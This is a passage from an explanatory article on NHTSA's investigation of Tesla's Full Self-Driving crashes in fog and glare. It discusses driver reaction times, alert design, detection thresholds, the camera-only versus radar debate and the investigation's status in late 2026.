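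At 30 m/s (108 km/h), a warning 2 s before impact leaves 60 m. Braking at 8 m/s² stops the car in 56 m, so it would just avoid a stationary obstacle if it braked at once. But a driver first has to notice the alert, look for the danger and move a foot to the pedal. The table uses 1.5 s for this, or 2.5 s for a driver who was looking away. These times are illustrative and do not come from the investigation.

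| Warning before impact | Distance left | Impact speed, braking after 1.5 s | Impact speed, braking after 2.5 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 60 m | 26 m/s | 30 m/s |
| 3 s | 90 m | 13 m/s | 26 m/s |
| 4 s | 120 m | stops in time | 13 m/s |
| 5 s | 150 m | stops in time | stops in time |

With a 2 s warning, the quicker driver brakes for only the last 15 m and the slower one does not brake. The quicker driver needs about 3.4 s of warning to stop, and the slower one about 4.4 s.

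A moving obstacle is easier to avoid. If the vehicle ahead is travelling at 20 m/s, the gap closes at 10 m/s, and a driver who is warned 2 s before the projected collision and brakes 1.5 s later hits it with a speed difference of about 4.5 m/s. Steering may also avoid a collision when there is too little room to brake.

How much an alert helps also depends on what the driver can see. In low sun, a person may be able to shade their eyes and see the car ahead. In thick fog, they may see no further than the cameras, so an alert warns them that something is wrong but doesn't show them where the obstacle is. The best response in that case is to slow down before any obstacle comes into view. If visibility is 60 m and the driver needs 1.5 s to react, the highest speed from which the car can still stop is about 21 m/s. A monitor that detected the fog early could slow the car itself and would depend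 less on the driver's reaction.

How quickly drivers respond also depends on what they expect of the car. NHTSA writes that drivers in the nine crashes may have been unaware that conditions had impaired FSD or that they were responsible for intervening. Tesla warns in its manual, under *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Limitations*, that fog and direct sun can significantly degrade performance. But the 15 public statements that NHTSA wants Tesla to assess include a company post that "FSD Supervised can drive in whiteout conditions" and a video, shared by chief executive Elon Musk, of a driver making espresso with the seat leaned back and the steering wheel out of reach.

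In 2025, Tanya Topka, who heads NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, had already told Tesla she was concerned about a function that might encourage drowsy people to use FSD. The July letter asks for Tesla's research on reaction times and on how the activities it permits affect a driver's ability to intervene. Without those data, it is hard to know whether 1.5 s or 2.5 s is more accurate, or whether both are too short.

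### A quieter alert and a new detector

In 2024, Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA has asked Tesla for its reasons and for any studies of the effect on safety. A driver watching the road may overlook a silent yellow symbol and so react later, even if the monitor detects the problem just as early. But drivers may learn to ignore an alert that sounds too often. Not Tesla App's *Tesla Adds New UI When FSD Camera View is Obstructed* reports that Tesla redesigned its obstructed-camera warning after drivers complained about distracting, repeated alerts in bad weather. It is unclear whether this was the same change.

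Lowering the monitor's threshold has a similar drawback, since warnings come earlier but more of them are false. NHTSA has asked Tesla what it has done since April 2023 to reduce false detections and needless braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes caused the system to miss more real hazards. On the day it sent this request, the agency closed a separate evaluation of unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas. According to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026), it cited the low demonstrated hazard to drivers. Needless braking can still cause harm, but a fatal crash is a strong reason to accept more of it. Without the counts of correct, false and missed detections, outsiders cannot judge whether Tesla has chosen a sensible threshold.

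Tesla also began work on an update to the detector itself on 28 June 2024, one day after submitting a report on the fatal Arizona crash to NHTSA. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes, though not necessarily prevented them, if the cars had already had it. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

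In an April 2025 earnings call cited in NHTSA's closing summary of the preliminary evaluation, Tesla said that another change, "direct photon-counting", eliminates the degradation caused by glare. Even if it does, better processing cannot recover all the detail lost when fog and dust scatter light before it reaches the camera. The change could also affect the monitor, because a threshold chosen for the old images may be wrong for the new ones. NHTSA has asked whether Tesla adjusted its thresholds for this reason.

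### Cameras alone or cameras with radar

Tesla's general position is that the system cannot drive itself and that drivers must be ready to intervene, according to ABC News' *US to probe Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' system after pedestrian killed*. Musk's main argument for using cameras alone is that ordinary radar adds more noise than information. In private messages quoted in Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe* (2026), he wrote that the "probability of safety will be higher with pure vision than vision+radar". He has also argued that people drive with their eyes, Jalopnik reports.

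In the same messages, Musk accepted that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but said no such radar existed. Electrek, which is openly critical of Tesla on this subject, says such radar is now widely available. It also reports that Tesla engineers had tried to persuade Musk to keep radar.

Radar works in sun glare, is much less sensitive than a camera to fog and dust, and directly measures the relative speed of the vehicle ahead. It might have helped in the crashes in which FSD lost track of the vehicle ahead, though pedestrians are harder for radar to detect. Lidar supplies its own light, which helps in darkness and low sun, but thick fog and dust also scatter its pulses.

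Musk's objection about noise is also less convincing for a monitor than for driving software. When radar and camera disagree, driving software must choose which to use, and a wrong choice may cause needless braking. A monitor can treat the disagreement itself as a reason to warn the driver and slow down, as in the sensor comparisons by Antonante and colleagues, though radar reflections would cause some false alarms.

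Tesla may have studied this trade-off itself. During the preliminary evaluation, it gave NHTSA an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. NHTSA has requested the test records and internal messages behind it. The document is not public, and Electrek was guessing from the title when it concluded that the document almost certainly shows that radar detects hazards cameras miss.

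### The state of the investigation in December 2026

Tesla's 24 answers to the July letter were due on 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of them, including those on "Radar Saves Us", the individual crashes, the driver alerts and false detections. The August deadline still applied to the questions about the detection algorithm, its thresholds and delays, and the change to the alert's colour and sound.

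The investigation still appears to be open, with no reported recall or closure. *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？* (试驾备忘录, 2026) treated it as ongoing on 5 December, but the article is labelled as AI-generated, so it is weak evidence. It also reports that version 15 of FSD, released in November, adjusts the car's speed differently in bad weather. This could reduce the need for a timely warning, but no published figures show how early or how much the car slows down.

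Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, question how much the public can learn from the redacted federal crash records. NHTSA has access to more information, and it may close the case or seek a recall. According to IT之家, the agency's previous engineering analysis of Tesla's driver assistance led to two recalls and software updates. Another software recall could change the detection thresholds, the alerts and the car's speed in fog, but it could not add radar to cars built without it.
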